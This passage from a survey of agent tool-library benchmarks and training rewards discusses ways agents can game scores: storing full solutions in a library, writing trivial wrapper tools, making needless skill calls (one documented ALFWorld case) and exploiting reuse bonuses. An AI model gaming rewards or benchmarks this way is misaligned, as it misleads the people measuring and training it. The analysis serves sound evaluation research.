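Sixty-four percent of cases were attributed to a rigid or awkward interface. A function might nearly fit the task but have a fixed output format, or need so much preparation that calling it saved little. Only 14 percent came from missing capabilities. In another 18 percent, the library offered a simpler way that the user failed to find or use properly, and the remaining 3 percent involved faults in the library.

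These shares are rough because a single GPT-5.6 Luna agent judged each case once, without running the simpler program it had in mind, and no human checked its labels. Luna was also one of the three users. The agent was asked which change to the library would have helped, which probably also biased it toward blaming the library rather than the user.

A companion test, LibraryUseBench, gives eight models the same human-written libraries, so differences in score come from the models using them. Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 66.9 points. The three regular users averaged 46.6 points with these libraries, even though their prompt put more emphasis on using them.

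The prompt can affect simplicity almost as much as the library does. With a short prompt asking it to use the library and write little code, Luna's programs scored 48.7 for simplicity, not far above the 44.3 they scored with no library. With the benchmark's usual prompt, they scored 60.4. Under the short prompt, Luna did not open the library at all in 24 percent of attempts, and it often wrote calls to well-known libraries from memory.

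Luna also did worse with less reasoning. At its lowest reasoning setting, it read 2 library files per problem instead of 15 and passed 51.4 percent of tests instead of 84.5 percent. In one attempt it needed stemming, which lets a search for "run" also find "running". It searched the library but displayed only the first 100 lines of results, which left out the relevant entry. It concluded that the library had no stemming, and the attempt scored 0. All six attempts with more reasoning used the built-in feature and scored between 79 and 96.

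Agents may also rewrite code that they have found and read. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents add features to real software projects over five turns. The agents read at least 98.9 percent of their own earlier functions that the reference solutions used, but called only 67 to 86 percent of them, depending on the model and software. By the fifth turn, half of the projects contained a rewritten copy of an existing function, while the share of tests passed had barely changed. Better libraries alone may not remove all the excess code.

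### Moving code into the library

LibraryDesignBench does not penalize the length of the library. This is reasonable for a general library, which may run to thousands of lines and serve far more programs than any benchmark contains. The 13 command-line programs could never save enough code to offset the length of such a library. But without a penalty, a maker can raise its score by storing a complete solution as one function. The user's program then shrinks to a single call and gets the full score, although the total amount of code is no smaller.

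Testing on held-out problems limits how much a maker can gain by storing complete solutions in its library, because it cannot store the solution to a problem it does not foresee. However, LibraryDesignBench also scores the two or three example problems the maker sees. Each task has about 16 problems. If a maker stores complete solutions to three examples and this raises their simplicity from 0.6 to 1, the score rises by 100 × 0.4 × 3/16, or 7.5 points, assuming every program passes all its tests. That is more than the 3.8-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Scoring only the held-out problems would remove this advantage.

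A score based on hidden problems still needs some penalty for the library's length. Without one, a maker could fill the library with functions that no user needs, and the score would fall only if those functions got in the users' way. One compromise is to divide the library's length by the number of programs that will probably use it, and count one share against each program in the test.

The result also depends on the unit of length. Measured in lines, the wrapper loses 3 because a renamed command takes as many lines as the original. Measured in characters, a wrapper that shortened a 30-character command to 5 would save 2,250 over the 90 fresh tasks where the agent calls it, far more than its three lines contain. Halstead volume avoids this problem because it counts a long name the same as a short one.

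Scores that combine size with correctness can rank a short program that fails some tests above a longer one that passes them all. In LibraryDesignBench, a program that passes 90 percent of its tests with a simplicity of 0.8 scores 65, while a fully correct program with a simplicity of 0.6 scores 60. The shorter program may be useless to someone who needs the behavior checked by the failed tests.

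One experiment shows a small trade-off of this kind. Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, working in OpenAI's Codex, extra guidance on writing libraries for agents: start from the short programs that users would ideally write, offer one call for each whole task, and test the result on fresh agents. The score rose from 44.1 to 46.4, and the cost of making a library nearly doubled. In a breakdown that weights the four languages equally, simpler programs added 2.5 points and lower correctness subtracted 0.9.

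A call that handles a whole task is short, but it may be hard to adapt when the task changes slightly. None of the four size measures would reflect this, and the benchmark does not test security, speed or ease of maintenance.

### Rewarding behaviour that compresses well

Compression can also be part of a training reward. *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes ReuseRL, which rewards an agent for solving tasks with sequences of actions that also appear in its other successful attempts.

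The agent first attempts a batch of tasks. Fixed rules turn each action in the successful attempts into a general label, such as "explore", "take" or "deliver". The system then builds a dictionary that contains every single label and some common sequences of two to four labels, called phrases. It joins frequent neighbours into a longer phrase only if that lowers the total description length:

cost(D) = length(D)/n + average(k) × log₂|D|

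D is the dictionary, |D| is the number of entries in it, and n is the number of successful attempts. For each attempt, k is the smallest number of entries that cover its whole sequence of labels. Identifying one entry takes log₂|D| bits. Unlike LibraryDesignBench, this formula also counts the size of the dictionary itself.

The system then deducts a penalty from the reward of each successful attempt:

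reward = R − λk/T

R is the reward for success, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and T is the maximum number of steps. Failed attempts receive no compression penalty.

One task in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, is to put a clean ladle on a countertop. The steps of a successful attempt might be labeled explore, explore, take, transport, transform, transport, deliver. If the dictionary contains "explore, take", "transport, transform" and "transport, deliver", then those three entries and a single "explore" cover all seven steps, for a total of four entries. In the ALFWorld experiments, R and λ were both 10 and T was 50, so the reward is 10 − 10 × 4/50, or 9.2. If the penalty counted steps instead of entries, the reward would be 8.6.

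Xu and colleagues trained small models, with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, using three different rewards. One counted only success, one also penalized every step equally, and one used ReuseRL's penalty. The cooking tasks require following a recipe, and the number puzzles require combining given numbers to reach a target.

| Test | Success only | Step penalty | ReuseRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, scenes like those in training | 84.3% | 96.4% | 97.1% |
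| ALFWorld, unfamiliar scenes | 79.9% | 91.8% | 93.3% |
| Cooking | 75.0% | 64.0% | 81.7% |
| Number puzzles | 68.5% | 77.0% | 80.4% |

On ALFWorld, most of the gain comes from discouraging wasted steps in any form. ReuseRL's lead over the step penalty is one scene out of 140 in the first test and two out of 134 in the second.

The cooking result is better evidence for compression. Some ingredients are already cooked when the game begins, but the recipe still includes cooking them, and cooking them again burns them. Agents with the step penalty usually cooked them anyway, and burned food accounted for 74 percent of their failures, compared with 3 percent with ReuseRL. The researchers found this explanation only after seeing the results.

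The labels also have to be meaningful. When the researchers assigned them at random on the number puzzles, success fell to 75.2 percent, lower than with the simple step penalty.

ReuseRL can favour common patterns over rare ones that the agent needs. It normally builds its dictionary from the current batch and a store of recent successes. In the cooking tasks, easy games dominated that store. Without the store, success on the hard games rose from 9.0 to 18.5 percent, probably because the dictionary no longer left out the longer patterns that hard recipes require.

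The phrases in ReuseRL's dictionary are not stored tools, because the agent never sees the dictionary and cannot call a phrase. It still has to choose every action itself. The phrase "Explore, take" contains no code and does not specify where to look or what to pick up. Another agent could not use the dictionary to solve a task. A phrase may also be common only because the tasks are alike, even if the agent learned nothing in one task that helped it in another.

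The penalty can even encourage an unnecessary action. If the dictionary contains "explore, take, transport, deliver" as one phrase but needs two entries to cover "take, transport, deliver", an agent can reduce its penalty by exploring when it already knows where the object is. This does not seem to have been a serious problem on ALFWorld, where successful attempts averaged 9.3 steps with ReuseRL, 8.7 with the step penalty and 15.3 with only the reward for success.

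## Task sequences in which the library persists

Most of the tests described so far score a library only after the agent has finished building it. In ordinary use, tasks keep arriving, and after each one the agent can write a tool, revise one, merge two that overlap or delete one that no longer helps. Testing the finished library shows how good it is, but not whether the agent made these decisions well and in time. Researchers measure that with a task stream, a sequence of tasks through which the library persists and changes.

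The value of the invented parser depends on when the agent writes it. Suppose the agent starts the 100 fresh tasks with an empty library, and the 12 messy invoices are spread evenly among them. A parser available for all 12 would add 8 solved tasks, or two-thirds of a task per invoice. Writing it after the first invoice would add about 7 solved tasks, while writing the same parser after the sixth would add 4. The wrapper adds nothing no matter when the agent writes it. If the agent had kept the answer table from its practice, it should delete the table once the practised questions stop coming.

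### Measures for a stream

The basic measure compares each task in the stream with the same task done alone. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, define the gain at position t as

gain(t) = score on task t with everything kept from earlier tasks − score on task t from a fresh start

Without this subtraction, a rising score might only mean that the later tasks are easier, and an agent that is learning might seem to get worse if the hardest tasks come last. The gain on the first task should be about zero, because the agent has not kept anything yet. A large gain there suggests noise or an unfair comparison.

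Averaging the gain over all positions gives one figure for the stream. To compare streams with different scoring, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the most the agent could have gained:

normalized gain = (average in the stream − average alone) / (maximum score − average alone)

An agent that averages 40 points out of 100 alone and 55 in the stream gains 15 of a possible 60 points, a normalized gain of 25 percent. The best of the 12 systems tested reached 25.4 percent.

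A stream of tasks can also test whether an agent revises what it has stored. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names. Halfway through, the names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

The order of the tasks can change the result. Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, ran the same household tasks and simulated science experiments in two orders. An agent that looks up similar past attempts succeeded in 57 percent of tasks on average when the easy ones came first and 69 percent when the hard ones came first. Researchers who test only one order could mistake its effect for a property of the agent. One bad tool written early can also affect every later task, so results within a sequence are not independent, and researchers need to repeat the whole sequence.

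*SkillFlow* (2026) also measures library growth and use, reporting the number of stored skills after each task and the share of tasks in which the agent reads or calls at least one of them. Steady growth with little use suggests that the agent is storing a record of each task rather than general tools. The total compute for a stream of tasks should include the compute used to write, test and revise tools, even those the agent never uses in a later task.

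### ContinualSkillBench

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *ContinualSkillBench*, which has five streams of 100 tasks each, in law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. They started from about 30,000 questions, mostly from existing benchmarks, and had a language model judge which tasks would teach skills useful for others. Each stream runs from easier to harder tasks. In finance, early tasks require finding a figure in a company's accounts, later ones require calculating a growth rate, and one near the end requires writing a program that calculates the company's cost of capital.

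After each task, the agent receives feedback from an automatic grader and can create or revise skills for the tasks that follow. For comparison, the agent also attempts each task with its history and library reset. Working in sequence raised the average score in 13 of 15 combinations of model and domain. Across all 15, the average rose from 44.0 to 51.1 out of 100. The largest gain was in healthcare, where GPT-5.3-Codex went from 37.9 to 61.4.

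This gain has several possible causes, because an agent working in sequence keeps the context of earlier tasks and the grader's feedback as well as its skills. Guan and colleagues therefore added a condition with plain in-context learning, which means learning from text in the prompt. The agent worked through the same sequence with the same context and feedback, but could not create or change skills. They tested two models in three domains:

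| Domain | Model | Alone | Context only | Context and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | GPT-5.3-Codex | 58.5 | 61.5 | 62.9 |
| Law | Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.6 | 60.8 | 59.5 |
| Finance | GPT-5.3-Codex | 43.5 | 48.2 | 49.5 |
| Finance | Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.4 | 39.8 | 44.2 |
| Healthcare | GPT-5.3-Codex | 37.9 | 65.5 | 61.4 |
| Healthcare | Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.2 | 65.8 | 63.1 |
| Average | | 46.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 |

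The library made almost no difference on average. It helped in three of the six combinations and hurt in the other three. Leaving out tasks where an agent failed to produce a valid answer gives nearly the same result, with averages of 58.5 for context only and 58.2 for context and library.

The library may suit questions with one exact answer better than open-ended ones. Agents with the library did better on exact-answer questions in five of the six combinations and tied in the sixth, while agents given only context did better on open-ended questions in five of the six. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills help with fixed procedures and strict formats but can tie an agent too closely to earlier solutions on open-ended tasks. The evidence that skills help with fixed procedures and strict formats is thin, because the published percentages imply that the library's advantage on exact-answer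 questions was seven more correct answers out of about 160.

GPT-4o, the weaker of the two models, wrote 384 skills over the five streams, including 97 for the 100 mathematics tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205 and called them more often. Guan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's library was fragmented because the model tended to store a narrow skill for each experience instead of combining related ones into a general procedure. An automatic grader also rated GPT-4o's skills lower.

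Yet GPT-4o gained 7.0 points from working in sequence despite its fragmented library, slightly more than Opus 4.7's 6.1. This may be because most of the improvement came from context. The researchers did not run GPT-4o with context only, so we can't tell whether its library helped or hurt.

### Separating the library from the context

An invented example shows how context can hide the value of a library. Suppose an agent works through a stream under four conditions and solves these percentages of the tasks:

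| | No library | Library |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier context | 50 | 57 |
| Earlier context kept | 58 | 59 |

An agent with both the library and its earlier context scores 9 points higher than an agent with neither, but the library accounts for only part of that gain. It adds 7 points for an agent with no earlier context and only 1 point for an agent that keeps its context. The library adds less in the second case because the record of an earlier session often contains the same code and lessons that the agent would put in a tool.

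ContinualSkillBench covers three of these four conditions. It omits the agent that has a library but no earlier context, so its results do not show how much the skills would help once the context is gone. An extra test comes closer to measuring this. Opus 4.7 scored 57.4 on the healthcare stream when it had only excerpts from earlier attempts, selected by search for each task, and 63.1 when it had its skills and the usual context. But the gap was only 1.8 points on the tasks where both versions produced a valid answer, so much of the difference came from failures to produce one.

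In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to test all four conditions with 11 models in four agent programs, but they have not yet published results. They point out that many of these programs automatically load project instructions or notes from earlier sessions, so an agent without a skill library may still have stored procedures unless researchers also clear this memory. Experts wrote the skills, so the experiment will measure the overlap between skills and memory but not the value of tools that agents make.

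Other studies compare whole memory setups. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a comparison between an agent that keeps its conversation and files through a series of research tasks and one that starts each task afresh. The difference measures the value of everything the agent kept, so it doesn't isolate the value of any tools among its files.

Wei and colleagues compared AWM, which stores written workflows, with an agent that only kept its history. On four interactive benchmarks, both averaged 49 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 30 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A basic agent scored 24 percent with Claude and 27 percent with Gemini.

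ReMem, which lets the agent discard and reorganize stored experience as it works, did much better, scoring 78 percent with Claude and 50 percent with Gemini. ReMem also reasons between actions, which helps by itself. ReAct, which does the same but has no such memory, scored 57 and 32 percent. ReMem's lead over ReAct suggests that managing stored experience well can matter, though ReMem stores records of past tasks rather than tools.

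In Asawa and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.4, keeping the full conversation in context gave a normalized gain of 20.1 percent and cost $18.40 per run. ACE, which maintains a written playbook, gained 8.6 percent and cost $62.80. Mem0, which extracts short memories and retrieves the relevant ones, matched the full conversation on both gain and cost, an exception to the paper's conclusion that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. These systems mostly store notes, so their results are only indirect evidence about libraries of code.

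### When a library should still help

A library should be most useful when the agent using it lacks the earlier context, either because it has started a new session without its history or because a different agent made the library. AutoGPT, for instance, had none of Voyager's experience when it used Voyager's library. In the invented example, the relevant figure for these cases is the 7-point gain, not the 1-point gain.

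A library may also help when the context is too long. In *LifelongAgentBench*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, up to 64 records of its own recent successes. On database tasks, its success rate rose from 19 percent with no records to 78 percent with 64. On operating-system tasks, it rose from 43 to 50 percent with 4 or 16 records, then fell to 42 percent with 32. On tasks that query a large network of facts, one record helped, but 16 did not fit in the computer's memory.

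These experiments replayed whole attempts and did not include a tool library, but they show where relying on context can fail. A tool can condense several long attempts into a few lines. In *SkillRL* (2026), an agent with short written skills succeeded more often and used shorter prompts than one that retrieved raw records of past attempts. SkillEvolBench found that raw records did slightly better on its held-out tasks, but losing some detail is easier to justify when the full record would not fit in the context.

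### Managing a growing library

The score for a whole task sequence depends on many decisions, but researchers can study one by changing a single rule. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents that made 50 or 100 attempts to improve a machine-learning model or a program for graphics chips. After each attempt, the agent could write lessons for later ones. In the basic version, the library only grew, and the oldest attempts dropped out of the prompt when it reached 32,000 tokens.

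Deleting any lesson that the agent had not selected for five attempts in a row raised scores by an average of 4.1 percent relative to the basic version. Turning proven lessons into permanent rules raised them by 3.0 percent, and merging near-duplicates by 2.2 percent. Scores rose more, by 8.6 percent, when the agent's context included a short summary of every past attempt and the agent could reopen the full record of any of them.

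The deletion rule may not work as well in a stream of different tasks. Tam and colleagues gave each task its own library, so a lesson that went unused for five attempts was probably out of date. In the invented example, a messy invoice appears in about one of every eight new tasks. Deleting tools that go unused for five tasks would often remove the parser before the agent needed it again.

Agents also have to decide whether a revision is an improvement. In *SkillGLoW* (2026), a system proposed new versions of its library over several rounds but kept only those that passed a check. By the final round, the library it had kept raised scores by 14.7 points over having no skills, while the versions proposed in that round raised them by an average of 9.6. Automatically accepting the latest version would have lost about 5 points, although some of this difference could be luck if the same tasks were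 used both to choose the library and to score it.

Li finds that maintaining a library is often worthwhile once it is large enough for irrelevant skills to interfere. In one system from Li's survey, success on ALFWorld's household tasks fell from 79.5 to 71.9 percent without maintenance. Maintenance is not worthwhile for a very short task sequence, which ends before the benefits outweigh the effort.

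A stream can include frozen tests to show which changes to the library helped. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a 12-round stream in which groups of similar program-repair tasks appear and later return. The researchers run the same hidden tasks before the first update and after each decision to accept or reject an update, so they can compare results before and after each one. They use separate tasks for a final test. The repeated test has only one task per group, so it measures an update's effect on the library as a whole much better than its effect on any one kind of repair.

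### The cost of making tools

*EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) counts the cost of writing skills as well as the cost of using them. The agent writes a skill either before attempting a task or after a first attempt, then attempts the task in a fresh session with that skill. Each skill serves only the task the agent wrote it for, so the benchmark is not a true stream.

In a test with GPT-5.4 mini on 12 tasks, solving the tasks directly cost $1.26 and scored 81.0 percent. Writing skills before attempting the tasks cost $3.75 in total, and writing them after a first attempt cost $4.13. Both methods scored 79.8 percent. An attempt with a skill was no cheaper than one without, so reusing the skills would never recover the money spent on writing them. But attempts with skills were faster, and would recover the writing time after 14 uses if the skills were written in advance, or 9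 if they were based on a first attempt.

In a further test on four tasks, an empty skill raised the average score by 19.8 points, compared with 4.1 for skills written in advance and 1.5 for irrelevant skills. A gain may therefore have little to do with a skill's content. Peng and colleagues suggest that the instructions for reusing skills, the fresh session and chance could all have contributed. They ran each version only once, so the size of the effect is unreliable, but the result is still a good reason to include an empty skill as a control.

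The full benchmark has a similar problem with losses. In three of the ten combinations of model and agent program, scores fell to about 1 percent or less in the condition where the agent was supposed to write skills after a first attempt. The agents stored no skills in those runs, so bad skills cannot have caused the fall.

*SkillCraft* (2026) reports much better results on token use. Agents that saved and reused combinations of tool calls cut it by 80 percent in the best case, but the benchmark's designers chose tasks in which the same combinations recur. Whether a library saves more tokens than it uses depends heavily on how often they recur.

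### How often tasks share structure

A library cannot help much if the tasks share nothing beyond what the agent already knows or can import, so a low gain on such a sequence is not evidence that the agent is bad at building libraries. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that the MATH questions had this problem.

Suppose a stream has 100 tasks in 20 groups of 5, and a tool made for one task helps only with others in its group. The first task in each group cannot benefit, which leaves 80 that can. If the right tool raises the success rate on those 80 from 50 to 70 percent, the average gain over the stream is at most 16 percentage points. If the stream instead has 10 pairs of related tasks and 80 unrelated ones, only 10 tasks can benefit, and the limit falls to 2 points.

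Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in experiments, where ReMem's advantage over keeping the plain history was larger on datasets whose tasks were more alike. The correlation between task similarity and this advantage was 0.72 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though each figure comes from only a few datasets.

Benchmark designers largely decide how often tasks share structure. In ContinualSkillBench, 69.5 percent of the tasks after the first need at least one main skill that an earlier task also needed. On average, earlier tasks cover 35.5 percent of a task's main skills. These rates depend on how closely two skills must match to count as the same. The first falls to 59.6 percent if skill names must match exactly and rises to 79.4 percent under a looser standard.

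Zheng and colleagues made sure that each of 22 database operations appeared at least 20 times in 500 tasks. They also left out the shorter operating-system tasks, after early tests showed that past attempts barely helped with them. This makes the benchmark better at detecting differences between memory methods, but also makes memory look more useful than it would if the shorter tasks were included.

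A capable model gains little from storing a procedure it already knows, such as how to sort a database table, even if the procedure is needed often. Asawa and colleagues therefore require the structure that tasks share to be something a model could not have learned in training, such as one database's obscure naming rules. They argue that researchers can't create such a sequence by joining questions from existing benchmarks, because those questions are meant to be varied and independent.

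ContinualSkillBench joins questions from existing benchmarks in this way, which may be one reason its skill libraries added so little. Its agents may also have learned, in part, how to satisfy the grader. On healthcare questions with exact answers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 32 percent when it answered each question alone and 86 percent when it answered them in sequence, with or without a library. Such a large gain probably came more from learning the expected answer format than from learning medicine.

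It is unclear how well these benchmarks match real work. Two or three experts judged whether each of Asawa and colleagues' tasks was realistic and whether early lessons would help later. But a realistic task can still repeat more or less often than it would in a real job. Neither Guan and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues compare the repetition in their streams with records of actual work. An agent that processes invoices may see the same format every day, while a research assistant may rarely meet the same problem twice. Researchers could run the same agent on several streams with different amounts of repetition and report the gain on each. Users could then look up the result closest to their own work.

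## Training rewards for observed reuse

A task stream can show how much a library helped over many tasks, but training needs a score for each attempt, including the one in which the agent wrote a tool. One way to score that attempt is to check whether the agent used the tool in a later task and, if it did, add a bonus to the earlier score. This takes much less compute than running extra tasks with and without the tool.

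### How SAGE rewards reuse

*Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGE, a training method for agents that write Python functions. SAGE uses AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, including Spotify and Venmo. AppWorld's 750 tasks come in groups of three, called scenarios, with similar instructions but different simulated users. In one scenario, the agent has to text relatives or roommates who don't have a Venmo account.

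At each step, the agent can use an app's commands directly, call a function from its library, or write a new function and run it immediately. A function that runs without error goes into the library. For training, SAGE gives the agent two tasks from the same scenario, one after the other. The agent starts the first task with an empty library and the second with the functions it wrote during the first. In the Venmo scenario, a trained agent wrote five functions for the first task, including one that finds contacts by their relationship to the user. It then solved the second task by calling all five.

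SAGE calculates both rewards after the second task:

R₁ = r₁ + [r₁ = 1] × [r₂ = 1] × u

R₂ = r₂ + [r₂ = 1] × u

Here r₁ and r₂ are the ordinary scores for the two tasks, from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning the agent completed the task. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The last term, u, is 1 if the agent used a function from the first task in the second, and 0 otherwise. An agent that solves both tasks and reuses a function therefore earns 2 points for each task instead of 1. The agent also loses 1 point for ending a task without writing any code.

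The bonus in R₁ gives the agent credit for writing a function that it needed later, which an ordinary reward for the first task cannot do. But the agent earns nothing for a useful function if it fails the first task, and it can earn at most one extra point, however much work the function saves.

SAGE uses these rewards in a version of GRPO (group-relative policy optimization), a common method of reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt with the average of the group:

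advantage of attempt i = Rᵢ − average reward of the group

Training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. The original GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but SAGE leaves this out.

SAGE runs each pair of tasks eight times and compares the eight attempts at each task with one another. The attempts at the second task start with different libraries, so one can score above average because it started with better functions, even if the agent made no better choices during that task.

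### Results on AppWorld

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 1,129 successful attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then trained it with SAGE. The main test has 168 tasks, three in each of 56 new scenarios. A scenario counts as solved only if the agent completes all three.

| Training and test | Tasks solved | Scenarios solved | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 | 3,613 |
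| GRPO without a library, after the same fine-tuning | 66.1% | 51.2% | 12.8 | 1,284 |
| SAGE | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |
| SAGE, with the library emptied for the test | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 | 1,937 |
| SAGE, trained on task scores only | 69.8% | 55.4% | 13.1 | 1,469 |
| SAGE, trained with a bonus for solving both tasks | 67.9% | 56.6% | 15.7 | 1,361 |

SAGE solved 8.9 percentage points more scenarios than GRPO without a library and used 59 percent fewer tokens. The library does not explain the drop in tokens, because GRPO used even fewer than SAGE when it started from the same fine-tuned model. The shorter attempts probably came from learning to imitate Claude during fine-tuning. GRPO solved about 51 percent of scenarios with or without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning does not explain why SAGE solved more.

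When its library of stored functions was emptied, the trained agent solved about one task fewer out of 168, but about three scenarios fewer out of 56. With the library, it solved nearly the same number of tasks, but more of them were in scenarios where it solved all three.

A likely reason is that an agent with a working function can repeat its first success, while an agent that starts afresh sometimes makes a mistake on the second or third task. The library may also have spread failures, with a flawed function from the first task sometimes causing later tasks to fail too. The published percentages imply that, in scenarios it did not fully solve, the agent solved about 19 tasks with the library and about 28 without it.

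With the library emptied, the share of scenarios SAGE solved was still 3.0 points higher than GRPO's. About a third of its lead therefore came from what the model had learned, and the rest depended on having the functions available. The library also reduced the trained agent's steps and tokens by about a quarter.

The last two rows of the table show results with different training rewards. One uses task scores only. The other adds a point to each reward whenever the agent solves both tasks, whether or not it reused anything. SAGE's reward did better than the first by 5.3 points and the second by 4.1. These gaps amount to only two or three scenarios, and the repeated tests all used the same trained models, so some of the difference could be due to luck in training.

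The reuse bonus made agents store more functions and use them more often. But attempts that used a stored function succeeded at about the same rate with all three rewards.

Agents trained with the bonus for solving both tasks used stored functions the least. Wang and colleagues suggest that early in training, agents solved many task pairs without reusing anything. The extra point then reinforced whatever they had done, including ignoring the library.

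### How far the gain extends

In the main test, the system used scenario labels to offer the agent only functions from the same scenario. Ordinary tasks would not have these labels. Wang and colleagues also tried three ways of finding functions without them. Matching the wording of the new task to that of earlier tasks worked almost as well as using the labels, solving 60.1 percent of scenarios, because tasks in the same scenario have similar and sometimes identical wording.

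Searching the functions themselves worked much worse. The agent solved 56.0 percent of scenarios, barely more than with an empty library, and 66.3 percent of tasks, 5 points fewer than with an empty library. The benefit therefore seems to depend on giving the agent functions from nearly identical tasks. This is transfer to new instances of a task, the shortest distance described earlier.

A harder test set includes two apps that never appear in training. SAGE solved 50.1 percent of these tasks and 32.4 percent of the scenarios, compared with 40.7 and 26.9 percent for GRPO. There is no result with an emptied library on this set, so the gain could come from the functions, a better model or both.

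When SAGE trained on longer chains, with all three tasks of each scenario in sequence, it solved 54.8 percent of scenarios instead of 60.7 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent writes most of the useful functions during the first task, and that the libraries differ more between attempts as the chain gets longer. In this version, a task earns a single bonus for making tools if any later task successfully reuses one of its functions, so a function that helps in both later tasks earns no more than one that helps in only one of them, although it is worth about twice as much.

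### Extra reward without extra success

SAGE gives its bonus when an agent reuses a function and succeeds, even if the function did not cause the success. Suppose an agent would solve two tasks without a wrapper function. If it writes one in the first task and calls it in the second, its reward for each task rises from 1 to 2, although the results are the same.

GRPO then reinforces the unnecessary call. Suppose the agent solves both tasks in all eight attempts and calls the wrapper in four of them. With ordinary rewards, every attempt scores 1, so every advantage is 0 and training changes nothing. With the bonus, the four attempts that call the wrapper score 2 and the other four score 1. The average is 1.5, so their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, respectively.

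The bonus can reinforce calls to a tool that makes success less likely. Let p be the chance of solving the second task without the tool and q the chance with it. If failed attempts score 0, the expected reward for the second task is p without the call and 2q with it, so calling the tool earns more whenever q is greater than p/2. A tool that lowered the success rate from 90 to 50 percent would still raise the expected reward from 0.9 to 1.0.

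The bonus can also rank the three invented tools in the wrong order. Suppose the agent has stored a tool and its second task is drawn at random from the 100 fresh ones. With the wrapper, the agent calls the tool in 90 of those tasks and solves 60, so it would earn the bonus in 50 to 60. It would earn the bonus in 8 to 12 with the parser and in at most 5 with the answer table. The wrapper would therefore earn at least four times as much as the parser, although the parser is the only tool that helps.

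Pairing similar tasks, as SAGE does, reduces this problem when the tasks are hard. If the second task always involves a messy invoice, the agent solves at least 8 out of 12 with the parser and at most 4 out of 12 with only the wrapper, so the parser earns the larger bonus. Pairing does not help with tasks the agent can already solve, because any tool it calls in them will earn the bonus.

### Ways to inflate reuse

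An agent could learn to raise a reuse bonus in at least four ways. Only one of them, needless calls, has direct evidence in the studies discussed here:

| Method | How it could raise the reward | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial wrappers | A renamed command fits almost every task, so the agent can reuse it almost every time | Inferred; SAGE's instructions forbid such functions, but there is no count of violations |
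| Splitting one tool into many | A bonus for each call or each tool grows with the number of pieces | Inferred; LAGO made more calls when it divided tasks into smaller parts, but it did not split its tools |
| Needless calls | The agent calls a tool that the task does not require | Documented, in an agent whose training had no bonus for use |
| Broad descriptions | A vague description matches more searches, so the tool shares the credit for more successes | Inferred |

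SAGE's instructions require a function to involve several steps and do more than return the result of one command. The function also must not resemble a stored function or call one. These rules discourage wrappers and duplicates, but they also forbid an agent from building larger tools out of smaller ones, the way DreamCoder built its sorting program. The rules appear only in the prompt, and the reward does not penalize an agent for breaking them.

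Splitting a tool into several functions helps the agent less under SAGE than under a bonus for each call, because SAGE gives one point whether the agent uses one function or five. Splitting could still raise the chance that at least one function fits the second task.

The needless calls come from a test in *Skill or Skip?* on one of ALFWorld's household tasks. The agent had to put a tomato on a microwave, which takes about 6 steps. It picked up the tomato, then called a skill for heating objects, although the task didn't require heating. It put the tomato down on a countertop and called the skill twice more, but both calls failed because it was no longer holding anything. It picked the tomato up again, heated it again and put it on the microwave, taking 18 steps in all.

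This attempt would score well under an ordinary reward for success. A bonus of one point for each call that runs without error would add two points for heating the tomato twice.

### A bonus for error-free calls

*Skill or Skip?* also tests a bonus of this kind. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld with GRPO in two ways. One agent had no skills. It earned 10 points for success and lost 0.1 for each invalid action. The other had a list of skills and the same reward, plus 1 point whenever a skill ran without error. These are some of the results during training:

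| Training step | No skills: tasks solved | Skills and bonus: tasks solved | Skill calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 21.4% | 11.13 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 12.25 |
| 25 | 44.5% | 66.3% | 2.84 |
| 30 | 52.3% | 48.3% | 0.97 |
| 40 | 79.7% | 59.3% | 2.45 |

The agent with skills was 21.8 points ahead at step 25 and 20.4 points behind at step 40. Its use of skills rose and fell without settling. At step 40, it succeeded in every attempt without a skill call, but in only 22.2 percent of attempts with one. The calls may not have caused the failures, since the agent could have turned to skills when a task was already going badly.

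The bonus did not make the agent call skills more and more often, so it was not clearly exploiting its reward. But the agent also didn't learn when not to use a skill. It is unclear how much of this the bonus caused, because the researchers did not train an agent with skills but no bonus.

A bonus for error-free calls is also a poor guide to a skill's value because it gives the same point whether the skill helps, harms or makes no difference. In the paper's 513 pairs of runs, access to skills turned a failure into a success in 13.5 percent of pairs and a success into a failure in 8.4 percent. It did not change the result in the other 78.1 percent.

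### Comparing a call with its alternative

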